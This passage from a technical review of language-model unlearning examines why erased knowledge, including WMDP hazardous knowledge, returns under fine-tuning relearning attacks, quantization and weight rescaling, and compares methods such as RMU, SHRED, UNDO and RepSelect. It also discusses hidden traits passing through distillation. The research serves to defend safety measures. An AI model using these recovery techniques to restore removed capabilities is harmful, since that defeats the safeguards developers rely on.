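Here Y is the answer to a question, θ is the model's weights after its original training, U is the erasure method and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Deeb and Roger's example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the erasure is complete, the treated weights should be the same, apart from randomness in training, as they would be if the true answer were 1949. Nobody can compute the mutual information for a large model, so accuracy on V serves as a substitute. High accuracy proves that the weights still hold the information, while accuracy near chance makes that unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

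Independent facts are hard to find for a concept such as Harry Potter, since many facts about a story can help a model guess others. Deeb and Roger therefore used the years in which unrelated twentieth-century events happened, and exam questions grouped into subjects with little in common. They also filtered WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, because some of its questions rely on the same information and others test a skill instead of a fact. They split each dataset into five parts of 157 facts, four for training and one for testing.

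They erased the facts using plain sentences but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, to check whether the erasure carried over to a different format. They tried several learning rates for the retraining and kept the one that recovered the most erased knowledge.

### The 88% figure

Deeb and Roger's main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained questions fell by no more than 5%. Their measure was the recovery rate:

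recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the treated model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

Also retraining the original model controls for anything the extra training teaches about answering questions in that format. For facts learned during pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Gradient difference and RMU had both clearly lowered accuracy before the retraining, so most of what they seemed to remove was still in the weights.

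The ratio slightly overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 70% on four-option questions after retraining. A treated model that had lost all the relevant knowledge would still score about 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 36%. At a recovery rate of 88%, the treated model would score 61.6%. Correcting both models' scores for guessing would lower that rate to about 81%.

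Deeb and Roger also tested invented birthdays, which they had to teach the model by fine-tuning before erasing them. Their results suggest that erasure can look more robust on facts learned this way than on facts from pretraining. This is a problem for TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors that models also learn about through fine-tuning. A method that resists relearning on TOFU may do worse on a concept such as Harry Potter, which appears throughout the pretraining data.

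The 88% figure is from 2024 and does not cover any self-distillation methods. Researchers have since used the split design to study why the knowledge comes back so easily.

### Which changes survive retraining

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the answer by applying principal component analysis to the model's activations. This method finds the directions along which vectors vary most and ranks them by variance. In Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set, the first few directions accounted for most of the variance. Xiao and colleagues call these the dominant components and the rest minor components.

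They measured how far retraining reversed the erasure along each direction v_k:

recovery_k = ⟨h_u − h_r, v_k⟩ / ⟨h_u − h_o, v_k⟩

Here h_o is the activation in the original model, h_u the activation after erasure and h_r the activation after retraining. Suppose the activation along a dominant direction is 10 in the original model, 2 after erasure and 9.5 after retraining. The recovery is then 7.5/8, or about 94%. If the values along a minor direction are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.65, the recovery is 0.05/0.4, or about 13%.

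Erasing knowledge with gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. The minor components changed much less, but a larger share of their change survived retraining. Xiao and colleagues report the same pattern for other erasure losses.

They explain the difference with a simplified model of training in which the network responds linearly to small changes in its weights. After T steps of retraining, recovery along a direction with variance σ_k² is approximately

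1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T)

where c is a positive constant. Suppose a dominant direction has 100 times the variance of a minor one. By the time the dominant direction has recovered 95% of its change, the minor one has recovered only 3%. Texts on a subject share the dominant directions, so almost any of them pushes the activations back the same way.

The formula also implies that the minor direction would recover 95% of its change after 100 times as many steps, so its recovery would only be delayed. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that retraining would never reliably restore the minor components, because the updates from different examples cancel out along those directions. Their analysis also assumes that the retraining text has the same dominant directions as the forget text.

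If the explanation is right, an erasure method should concentrate on the minor components. Xiao and colleagues propose Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which subtracts the average direction and the top components from each activation before computing the erasure loss, so the loss does not push the model to change along those directions.

Xiao and colleagues added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a suppression method that trains the feed-forward layers to produce outputs unrelated to their original ones. They also combined MCU with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradient instead of the activations. They erased all the facts, retrained the model on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and on MMLU, the general exam.

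| Method | MMLU | Cybersecurity after erasure | Cybersecurity after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
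| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

MCU alone lowered accuracy after retraining by less than 1 point for RMU and by about 4 points for MLP Breaking. When added to CIR, it lowered accuracy by about 7 points for RMU and 6 points for MLP Breaking. The theory suggests that MCU alone should have a larger effect. One possible reason it doesn't is that a loss defined on minor components can still change the dominant ones, because all the activations depend on the same weights. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the weight update need not stay within the minor components.

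CIR made a larger difference in MLP Breaking, where it lowered accuracy after retraining by nearly 19 points and preserved MMLU scores. CIR also avoids dominant components, so this result supports the explanation better than MCU's own results do. The best setup ended at 31.6% accuracy, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but it combines three suppression techniques and the test includes no oracle.

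### Relearning after direct edits to the weights

Suslik and colleagues instead argue that erased concepts return because most methods leave the token embeddings unchanged. To test EMBER, their edit to the embeddings, they retrained models on paragraphs about each of 18 concepts, with any direct answers to the test questions removed. They made two passes through the paragraphs, by which time the scores for RMU and CRISP had levelled off.

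Their strongest method combines EMBER with a similar edit to the feed-forward layers. They factorise the layers' activations into features, select those that belong to the concept and remove the corresponding directions from the weights:

W ← W − δ · (W f) fᵀ

Here W is a weight matrix, f is a direction of length 1 and δ sets the strength. For example, if a row of W is (3, 4) and f is (1, 0), a δ of 1 changes the row to (0, 4). The edit applies only to neurons that contribute to the selected features, fewer than 5% of all neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It involves no gradient training.

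The table shows average accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the erased concepts.

| Method | Llama: erased | Llama: retrained | Gemma: erased | Gemma: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 43.4 | 56 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 32.9 | 55 |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2 | 47 | 29.9 | 47 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9 | 52 | 29.2 | 42 |
| Full factorisation method | 29.1 | 35 | 37.7 | about 44 |

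Before erasure, Llama scored 84.4 and Gemma 73.3. Retraining therefore restored about 77% of the accuracy that RMU had removed from Llama and 82% of what CRISP had removed, but only about 11% of what the full factorisation method had removed. The factorisation method still damaged related knowledge. It lowered Llama's accuracy on open-ended questions about similar subjects from 79.3% to 56.1%, though RMU and CRISP lowered it further, to 44.9% and 43.4%. The factorisation method also lowered Llama's MMLU score from 65.0% to 60.4%.

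A smaller comparison on five concepts helps separate the effect of editing embeddings from that of editing weights directly. On Llama, retraining raised accuracy from 45.0% to 54.2% when only the feed-forward layers had been edited, and from 40.8% to 52.6% when only the embeddings had. With RMU, accuracy rose from 23.0% to 67.9%. The factorisation method therefore resisted relearning fairly well even with the embeddings intact, although it had also removed less to begin with. Suslik and colleagues conclude that methods that locate a concept and then edit it are inherently more resistant than methods that fine-tune. Their results fit this explanation at least as well as the one based on embeddings.

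Suslik and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique that favours weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. For RMU and CRISP, the technique changed accuracy after retraining by only about 1 point. They attribute this to how little of the network those methods update, since earlier work had found that the technique helps more when training can change all the weights.

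The final 35% on Llama is hard to interpret without an oracle. Paragraphs about Harry Potter can help a model rule out wrong options without stating the answer, so a model that had never encountered the series might also score above 25% after reading them. Suslik and colleagues also warn that a knowledgeable attacker might exploit the separate output embeddings, which EMBER leaves unchanged.

### A self-distillation method against an oracle

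The relearning test of SHRED, the self-distillation method that needs no retain set, includes an oracle. Hu and colleagues retrained each model for 200 steps on 40 of the 400 erased question-answer pairs from TOFU. The table shows how much the average probability of the correct answers rose.

| Model | Rise in probability | Rise beyond the oracle's |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.05 | – |
| SHRED | 0.15 | 0.10 |
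| NPO | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| RMU | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Beyond what the oracle learned, NPO's rise was about four times SHRED's and RMU's about six times.

Hu and colleagues do not say whether the score includes the 40 examples used for retraining. If it does, memorising them perfectly could alone raise the average by almost 0.10, because they make up a tenth of the forget set. This might explain all of the oracle's rise and part of SHRED's rise of 0.15, but the rises for NPO and RMU are too large to explain this way.

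Hu and colleagues also report starting scores that conflict with their main results. Before the retraining, NPO and RMU both gave the correct answers a probability near zero, but in the main results on TOFU the figures were 0.294 for NPO and 0.823 for RMU. An RMU model that started at 0.823 could not rise by 0.67, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The relearning test must therefore have used a different RMU model from the main comparison, perhaps one treated more aggressively. They may not have measured the robustness of the model that looked best at preserving utility.

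Deeb and Roger's warning about facts learned by fine-tuning applies here too, so all the rises might be larger for facts from pretraining. The warning doesn't explain SHRED's lead, since every method in the test had the same advantage.

### Harmless fine-tuning and lower precision

An erased concept may also return when nobody is trying to recover it, for example if a company fine-tunes a treated model to answer questions about its products. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Chongyu Fan and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can undo an erasure.

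The analysis of dominant components suggests a possible reason. If erasure mostly changes directions that many kinds of text share, training on unrelated text might move the activations back along them. But Xiao and colleagues' formula assumes that the retraining text resembles the forget text, and their main experiments retrain on facts from the erased subject, so neither provides direct evidence about retraining on a customer-service dataset.

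Lower numerical precision could reverse an erasure without any training. Developers often quantise a model, which means rounding its weights to a small set of values so that it needs less memory. If erasure changes a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, both values round to 0.4 at the nearest tenth, so that part of the erasure disappears. A change from 0.42 to 0.56 would survive because 0.56 rounds to 0.6. Methods that preserve other knowledge by making many small changes could be especially vulnerable.

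Suslik and colleagues cite *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, 2024) among the evidence that erased knowledge is recoverable. Hu and colleagues found that SHRED works just as well with "8-bit" training, but this doesn't show whether its erasure would survive rounding of the model's weights. They stored the optimiser's running averages in 8 bits to save memory, but kept the weights in 16 bits.

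### Why the scores cannot be ranked together

SHRED's rise of 0.15 should not be compared directly with the full factorisation method's 6-point rise to decide which method is better. RMU's results show why, since RMU appears in all three sets of relearning experiments from 2026.

| Experiment | Retraining data | What the score measures | RMU after erasure | Rise after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
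| Suslik and colleagues, Llama | Paragraphs without the answers | Multiple-choice accuracy | 22.8% | 47 points |
| Suslik and colleagues, Gemma | Paragraphs without the answers | Multiple-choice accuracy | 43.4% | 13 points |
| Xiao and colleagues, cybersecurity | 80% of the erased facts | Accuracy on the other 20% | 28.7% | 26 points |
| Xiao and colleagues, biosecurity | 80% of the erased facts | Accuracy on the other 20% | 26.7% | 23 points |
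| Hu and colleagues, TOFU | 10% of the erased answers | Probability of correct answers | Reported as near zero | 0.67 |

Accuracy rose by between 13 and 47 points for the same method. In Suslik and colleagues' experiment, the rise was much smaller on Gemma than on Llama, probably in part because Gemma had less to regain: RMU had lowered its accuracy by only 30 points, compared with 62 for Llama. A rise also looks larger when accuracy starts below chance. In Xiao and colleagues' test, the accuracy of the model treated with MLP Breaking with CIR rose from 20.2% to 37.2%, but nearly 5 of those 17 points only brought it back to blind guessing.

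Probability and accuracy can also rise by different amounts. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.20 and the strongest wrong option 0.30. Raising the correct option to 0.35 makes the model's answer right, so a gain of 0.15 in probability raises accuracy on that question from 0% to 100%. If the wrong option had a probability of 0.60, the same gain would leave accuracy unchanged.

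The length and intensity of retraining also matter. Hu and colleagues stopped after 200 steps, while Suslik and colleagues made two passes through their paragraphs at a single learning rate. Deeb and Roger tried several rates and used the most successful. A setting that quickly reverses RMU may work poorly against a direct edit, so testing only one setting can make some methods look more robust than they are.

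Comparisons within a single experiment avoid most of these problems. SHRED did better than NPO and RMU in Hu and colleagues' test, but this is only one test, on invented authors. The relearning experiments by Suslik and Xiao and their colleagues focus on suppression and direct edits. Hu and colleagues also started every treated model from the original weights, so their test cannot show how much of the remaining knowledge comes from those weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues isolated the effect of the starting weights by training students with different ones to match the same oracle.

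## Why does distilling into damaged or fresh weights resist relearning?

Lee, Foote and colleagues trained student models to imitate an ideal teacher, an oracle that had never learned the unwanted material. If imitation can remove a capability from a model that already has it, it should do so with this teacher.

### Matching an oracle

The researchers trained language models from scratch, using a version of Google's Gemma 2 design scaled down to about 100 million parameters. They trained the base model on about two billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and the oracle on about one billion tokens of English. The goal was to erase the base model's Korean ability while keeping its English.

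They then trained two students to imitate the oracle on a mixture of English and Korean text. One student started from the base model's weights and the other from random weights. Training minimised KL(teacher‖student), so the targets on Korean text were the predictions of a model that had not learned Korean.

Both students learned to imitate the oracle almost perfectly, with a KL divergence close to zero. The researchers then fine-tuned the oracle and both students on about eight million tokens of Korean. They repeated this 500-step attack at ten learning rates and used the attacker's best result at each check. The student that started from the base model's weights regained Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights regained it slowly, at about the same rate as the oracle. An experiment with 300-million-parameter models showed the same pattern when multiplication and division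 were erased and addition and subtraction were kept.

The students had the same teacher, the same training text and nearly the same outputs, so the difference in relearning must come from their starting weights. A model with two weights, a and b, and output a·b shows how this can happen. Let an output of 4 represent the unwanted knowledge, and let the original model have a = 1 and b = 4. Training it to output 0 changes each weight in proportion to the other, so a falls four times as fast as b at first. If the steps are small, a reaches zero while b is still about 3.87. A student with fresh weights might instead end up with a = 0.1 and b = 0. An attacker then trains both students towards an output of 4, using the loss ½(4 − ab)² and a step size of 0.05.

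| Student | a | b | Output | Output after one step of relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started from the original weights | 0 | 3.87 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Started from fresh weights | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |

The gradient for a is proportional to b, so the large b left over from the original model lets a recover almost at once. The training that brought the output to zero did not remove b, because the loss reached its minimum when a reached zero.

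UNDIAL, SHRED, ELM, DUET and LEAF-OPD all start the student from the original weights. The experiment implies that a better teacher would not be enough to make them resist relearning, since no teacher could be better than the oracle. However, the models were small and briefly trained, and Korean is a much broader target than Harry Potter. The experiment shows that imitation can leave a capability in the weights, but not how much of a narrower concept would remain in a large model.

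### Distilling a suppressed model into fresh weights

A developer has no oracle to imitate, but can make a rough substitute by suppressing the capability in the original model. Lee and colleagues use the suppressed model to teach a student that starts from random weights, a procedure they call Unlearn-and-Distill. They tried gradient difference, maximum entropy and representation misdirection (RMU) as the suppression method.

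The student reads Korean text during distillation, but it should learn little Korean from the teacher's predictions for that text. Maximum entropy raised the base model's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would give a loss of 12.45, so the teacher predicted Korean text little better than chance.

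Students distilled in this way resisted relearning better than their suppressed teachers. In some cases, they were nearly as resistant as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. Like the oracle experiment, this result supports the explanation that a suppressed model keeps the capability in its weights, while a fresh student is trained only on that model's outputs.

Distillation fails if the suppressed model's outputs still reveal the unwanted capability. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU suppressed multiplication and division poorly, and the distilled student relearned them quickly. The original model had answered about 87% of these problems correctly, and about 87% of the addition and subtraction problems it was meant to retain. At the lowest learning rate tried, RMU still left 23% accuracy on multiplication and division and reduced accuracy on addition and subtraction to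 76%. Higher rates lowered both accuracies further. Maximum entropy, at the setting the researchers chose, left 1% accuracy on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction.

A teacher can also reveal unwanted knowledge on harmless text. Suppose a company has data centres in two cities, one of them secret, and the teacher has learned both locations. When the next word in a harmless sentence should be the location of a data centre, the teacher may give some probability to both cities, and the student can learn the secret from the probability given to the secret city. The researchers encountered a related problem when they suppressed a small model's ability to tell short children's stories involving trees and distilled it into a smaller model, which was still vulnerable to relearning.

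In an online exchange with Lee and colleagues, an unlearning researcher questioned whether using a suppressed teacher offers any advantage over ordinary data filtering. If an RMU-treated model produces noise on harmful text and its usual predictions elsewhere, it works much like a classifier that decides which text to skip. Lee and colleagues replied that suppression requires labels for only a small sample of data, and that a developer can check the teacher's behaviour before running distillation. The researcher responded that a classifier could also learn from a small labelled sample. They also disagreed about whether a suppressed model's predictions on harmless text differ from the original's in ways that matter, which nobody in the exchange had tested.

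The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The distilled students trained for as many steps as the original models, so the procedure saved labelling but little computation. The researchers had expected distillation to need less. They suspect that their temperature setting slowed it down, or that the original models had trained so briefly that distillation seemed to need a lot of computation by comparison.

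### Overwriting part of the weights

Lee and colleagues' cheaper method, a form of noised distillation, starts the student from a damaged copy of the teacher instead of a random network. They call it UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The developer suppresses the capability, partly overwrites a copy of the suppressed model, and trains the copy to imitate the suppressed model. Each weight θ in the copy becomes

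θ′ = (1 − α)·θ + α·β·N

where N is a random value of the kind used to start training a new network. The mixing coefficient α controls how much of the old weight disappears, and β controls the size of the noise. With α at 0 the copy is undamaged, and with both α and β at 1 it is a fresh network.

Suppose a weight is 0.050 and the random draw is −0.040. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.050 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.040) = 0.020 − 0.0024 = 0.0176. Most of the change comes from shrinking the old weight to 40% of its value rather than from the noise. This is consistent with the researchers' finding that robustness depended much more on α than on β. Bias terms receive no noise, so they only shrink.

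Shrinking alone disrupts how the layers work together, but it doesn't destroy information, because dividing every weight by 0.4 would restore the suppressed model. Distillation has to repair the layers using only the teacher's outputs. Those outputs lack the unwanted capability, so training doesn't specifically reward rebuilding the parts that supported it.

Distillation stops when the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on what it should keep, or after one pass through the original training data. A larger α does more damage, so the student needs more steps to recover. To measure the trade-off, Lee and colleagues compare performance P on the unwanted capability after a relearning attack:

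robustness = (P_UNDO − P_suppressed) / (P_filtered − P_suppressed)

For example, suppose the attack brings the suppressed model to 90% accuracy on multiplication and division, a model trained on filtered data to 50%, and UNDO's student to 70%. The robustness is then (70 − 90)/(50 − 90), or 0.5. A score of 1 means that the attack brings UNDO's student no higher than the model trained on filtered data.

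Raising α from 0.1 to 0.8 increased both robustness and computation. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with computation, and even α = 0.2 gave some protection, but for arithmetic, relearning slowed noticeably only once α reached about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much computation. The suppression step required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, and the distillation data needed no labels.

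The intermediate settings offer a less favourable trade-off. The online critic estimated that a robustness of 0.5 takes about 30% of the computation needed to train from scratch, and had hoped for nearly full robustness at around 1%. The researchers respond that no earlier method offered this kind of trade-off. They add that companies often distil large models into smaller ones anyway, so suppressing a capability first may add little computation. That argument is stronger for Unlearn-and-Distill, whose student is a new model of any size, than for UNDO, whose student is a damaged copy of the teacher and therefore the same size.

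### Attacks of 40 and 500 steps

Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with other methods before relearning, after 40 steps of relearning and after 500 steps. UNDO used a maximum-entropy teacher, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1. The other methods included gradient difference, maximum entropy alone, UNDIAL, RepNoise and sharpness-aware minimisation.

Gradient difference and maximum entropy removed Korean or multiplication while keeping English or addition, but the removed capabilities returned quickly during relearning. RepNoise and sharpness-aware minimisation, both designed to make erasure more durable, also deteriorated under the longer attack. In both experiments, UNDO kept a better balance between preserving wanted capabilities and suppressing unwanted ones at every attack strength. It also did better than UNDIAL, whose student learns by imitation too but starts from undamaged weights.

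More recently, Xiao and colleagues also found that sharpness-aware minimisation had only a weak effect. It sometimes reduced relearning slightly, but the gains were inconsistent and often came with losses in other abilities.

UNDO also involved much more training than the methods it was compared with. At α = 0.6, distillation used about 35% of the pretraining data for the language models and 20% for the arithmetic models, whereas suppression by gradient difference or maximum entropy took at most 100 steps. This comparison alone therefore can't establish whether the damage or the extra training made UNDO more resistant to relearning. In the oracle experiment, the students also went through a full round of distillation, and the one with undamaged weights still relearned quickly, so long training was not enough without a change to the starting weights.

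### A larger model and hazardous knowledge

The researchers then tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about two billion parameters, to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge tested by WMDP, using teachers treated with either maximum entropy or RMU. The attacks varied the text, question format, passage length and learning rate. Some also shrank the weights slightly before relearning, which hurt RepNoise more than other attacks did.

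UNDO made both suppression methods more resistant to relearning, but the students scored an average of 4.88% lower on MMLU, the general exam. Other methods reached a similar balance between MMLU scores and resistance, so UNDO did not have the clear advantage it had in the small models.

The developers of Gemma-2-2B trained it on two trillion tokens, while Lee and colleagues could distil on only 300 million (0.015% as many), which limited how much damage they could repair. They set β to zero for these runs, so the overwriting only shrank the weights.

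| α | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

At α = 0.6, the setting that worked well on the small models, the student did no better than guessing on MMLU, so the main WMDP experiments used 0.25. If Gemma needed the same share of its training data as the small language model, repairing it at α = 0.6 would take about 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what Lee and colleagues used. They expect a company with the original training data and enough computing power to do better, but they have not shown that the method would then regain its advantage.

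The last row of the table also shows a risk with any method that damages weights. A network may relearn slowly because it has lost general abilities, so slow relearning is meaningful only if the model still works. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found this kind of slow relearning among models treated with existing erasure methods. It measured how much each treatment changed the model's internal structure on target text and on general text, then ran a relearning attack. Models with large changes on general text recovered little of the target because their overall behaviour had collapsed. Two RMU-treated models that had changed mainly on the target regained about 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy.

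### Is damage to the weights necessary?

A few months after the paper, its first author, Bruce Lee, made a broader argument, which he presented as a personal view. Neural networks learn weights that help with prediction, and the same weights support many behaviours, so a developer can't take out a capability as a separate part. Removing one robustly would mean rebuilding much of this shared structure, and the compute needed should grow with the amount that has to change. Lee suspects that no method can do this with little compute in today's dense networks.

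On this view, robust removal requires enough damage to the weights, but the developer must also restore the wanted abilities and check that the unwanted one does not return. Lee allows that suppression, which takes less compute, may be good enough where a determined attack is unlikely.

Later work on larger models also found that filtering material out of the training data resists relearning better than suppressing it afterward. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared models trained on filtered data with models treated with RMU, then fine-tuned them on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, models whose training data had individual medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens to regain baseline performance as RMU-treated models. Models trained without whole medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many. The advantage of filtering grew with model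 size. But the experiment included only one suppression method and no distilled student, so it doesn't test whether damage and distillation would close the gap.

The oracle experiment shows that one kind of training from intact weights fails, and the UNDO experiments show that damaging all the weights can help. Neither result proves that damage is necessary, because a more selective edit might remove the capability without widespread damage.

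In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) claim to have found one, in reply to Lee and colleagues' doubts. Like Xiao and colleagues, they attribute easy reversal to weight changes in the directions along which activations vary most, and they add that retained text uses the same directions. They simulated an attack on Llama-3.1-8B and measured what share of the weight change in the directions they analysed fell in the 50 most prominent for the forget set. The share was 34% for the attack, 33–41% for existing erasure methods, and about 6% for their method.

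The method computes the gradient of the forget loss for each weight matrix and uses singular value decomposition to find the gradient's main directions, each with a strength λ. It then multiplies the gradient's component along each leading direction by λ_min/λ, where λ_min is the smallest λ among those leading directions. If λ_min is 2, a component of 10 along a direction with λ = 100 shrinks to 0.2. Components along the weakest leading direction and all the remaining directions don't change. The update therefore concentrates on features specific to the forget text. The approach resembles Xiao and colleagues' use of minor components, but it acts on the gradients instead of the activations used to compute the loss.

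Sondej and colleagues tested their method on three models and five targets, including WMDP's hazardous knowledge, facts about real people and abusive behaviour. In all 15 combinations, unwanted answers were still less probable after a fine-tuning attack than before erasure, and this drop was 4 to 40 times larger than with the best of five other methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability per token of hazardous biology answers was 0.017 after erasure and 0.033 after the attack. MMLU accuracy stayed within 1–2% of the original.

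These results weaken the claim that robust removal must take a lot of compute, but they come from an easier test than the one Lee and colleagues used. The biology attack trained for ten passes over 282 short texts, far less than eight million tokens of Korean. The test also had no oracle to show how much a model without the knowledge would have learned from those texts. All the methods had to stop before their predictions on Wikipedia text changed by more than a small fixed amount. Within that limit, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and RMU had barely reduced the probability of hazardous biology answers even before the attack, so much of the new method's lead on that task came from erasing more in the first place.

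The advantage was also small in absolute terms for some targets. On answers that encourage animal abuse, the remaining reduction in probability per token was only 13%. Sondej and colleagues point out that these reductions multiply, making a particular 50-token answer about a thousand times less likely (0.87⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001). However, that figure applies to one exact answer, and an attacker could use any of many harmful ones.

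Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue that erased knowledge is harder to recover the further a model moves from its original weights. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) question whether distance explains this robustness. Random noise can move a model a long way while ruining it, so they measured which weights had changed. Their score is high when the changes fall on weights that matter more for the text to be forgotten than for the text to be retained.

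They compared the score with the amount relearned by 30 models that still worked well. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less relearning. The correlation was −0.78 for their score and −0.36 for distance. When they excluded the models made with their own erasure method, it was −0.74 for the score and −0.10 for distance.

That erasure method zeroes the weights that matter for forget text but not for retain text. On a one-billion-parameter model trained on TOFU, relearning attacks raised the score for extracting forgotten answers by 0.058 on average, compared with 0.122 for NPO at about the same utility and 0.008 for an oracle. On Qwen2.5-14B, the method lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and further training on retained material did not restore it. The same edit also lowered the MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%.

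Setting weights to zero also damages the model, and this method moved the one-billion-parameter model about 100 times as far from its original weights as NPO did. The result fits Lee's view that some damage is necessary, but it suggests that the damage should be limited to selected weights. Lee and colleagues consider targeted noise a promising way to reduce the compute UNDO needs, although they expect it to work better for narrow facts than for broad capabilities such as deception, which probably involve many parts of a network.

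### Can hidden knowledge pass through the teacher's outputs?

Lee's explanation assumes that a student with fresh weights receives only what the teacher's outputs express. Research on "subliminal learning" provides some support for this assumption. It found that a teacher can pass a hidden trait to a student through apparently unrelated text, but that the transfer failed when the two models started from different weights.

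*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), however, reports that distillation can pass on a teacher's trait through text on other subjects. Researchers gave a teacher a trait, had it generate such text, and trained students on it. The trait became easier to detect in the students as the number of examples grew. Transfer was noisier between models from different families, but a larger dataset might still reveal traits that a small pilot would miss.

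These experiments studied traits added to a teacher, and a suppressed capability might behave differently. They still matter for UNDO, because its student keeps part of the teacher's weights and needs a large amount of distillation data. A fresh student should be safer in this respect because it shares no starting weights with its teacher. Repeating the relearning test after distillation runs of different lengths would show whether more data brings back the suppressed capability.

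### Slow relearning is not a guarantee

A model that never saw the unwanted data may still learn it quickly under some attacks. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that recovery is not guaranteed to be slow just because the weights lack the information. Two models can contain the same information and compute exactly the same outputs, yet learn at different speeds because their weights have different scales.

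The two-weight model shows why. The fresh student had a = 0.1 and b = 0, and one step of relearning brought its output to 0.002. Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 gives a = 1 and b = 0, which leaves the output at 0. The same relearning step then brings the output to 0.2, a hundred times as far, although rescaling added no knowledge.

Rosati and colleagues also tested the idea on two 6.9-billion-parameter models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. By rescaling weights without changing either model's outputs, they could nearly remove the difference in how fast the models relearned, or reverse it. They conclude that the apparent protection from filtering may have little to do with the missing information. Their attacks used plain gradient descent with a limited number of steps, and they note that other optimisers need a separate analysis.

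The objection applies to UNDO too, since shrinking the weights changes their scale. In the two-weight model, the student that started from the original weights had b = 3.87. Shrinking b to 40% cuts the output after one relearning step from 3.0 to 0.48, even though b still holds the old knowledge at a smaller scale. An attacker could reverse this with a larger step size. Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates, which should have revealed a simple effect of this kind but might miss differences in scale between parts of a network. Testing rescaled versions of UNDO's students would help distinguish lost knowledge from slower learning.

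### Why UNDIAL did badly and SHRED did well

UNDIAL and SHRED both train a student from the original weights. UNDIAL did badly in Lee and colleagues' relearning tests, but in SHRED's own tests, models trained with SHRED relearned much less than models trained with suppression methods. Both results can be right because the tests involved erasing different kinds of knowledge.

SHRED's test used the invented authors in TOFU. Relearning one author's birthday teaches the model little about another's, so retraining on a tenth of the answers mainly reveals facts that the erasure had hidden. Korean text is more closely connected, because almost any passage gives practice in vocabulary and grammar that the rest of the language uses. One surviving set of weights could support the whole language. Lee and colleagues also used a larger attack and searched for the most effective learning rate.

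The teachers' targets may matter even more. UNDIAL lowers only one logit at each position. If the text to be forgotten is an invented birthday, the result can be a fluent wrong date. In Korean text, the other likely tokens are usually sensible Korean too, so a student has to know the language to imitate the teacher. SHRED might have the same problem, because its teacher keeps the original predictions at half the positions by default. Even a student with random weights could learn some Korean from either teacher. Maximum-entropy targets avoid this by giving nearly equal probability to every token in Korean text.

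Sondej and colleagues also found UNDIAL weak, but their result is more limited evidence about relearning. With five examples of hazardous biology answers in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 51.0% after UNDIAL and 51.7% without treatment. They strictly limited how much the model could change on other text, so UNDIAL may have removed very little to begin with. They avoided TOFU because Deeb and Roger had warned about facts added by fine-tuning.

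SHRED's good result is also consistent with the oracle experiment, because Hu and colleagues found that the SHRED-treated model still regained more of the erased knowledge than their oracle did. Distilling that model into random weights and repeating their test would show how much of the difference comes from its inherited weights.

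## Does the comparison hold for image generators?

Developers also erase concepts from image generators. These concepts include an artist's style, a cartoon character, a real person's face and nudity. Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a family of public models that turn a written prompt into an image.

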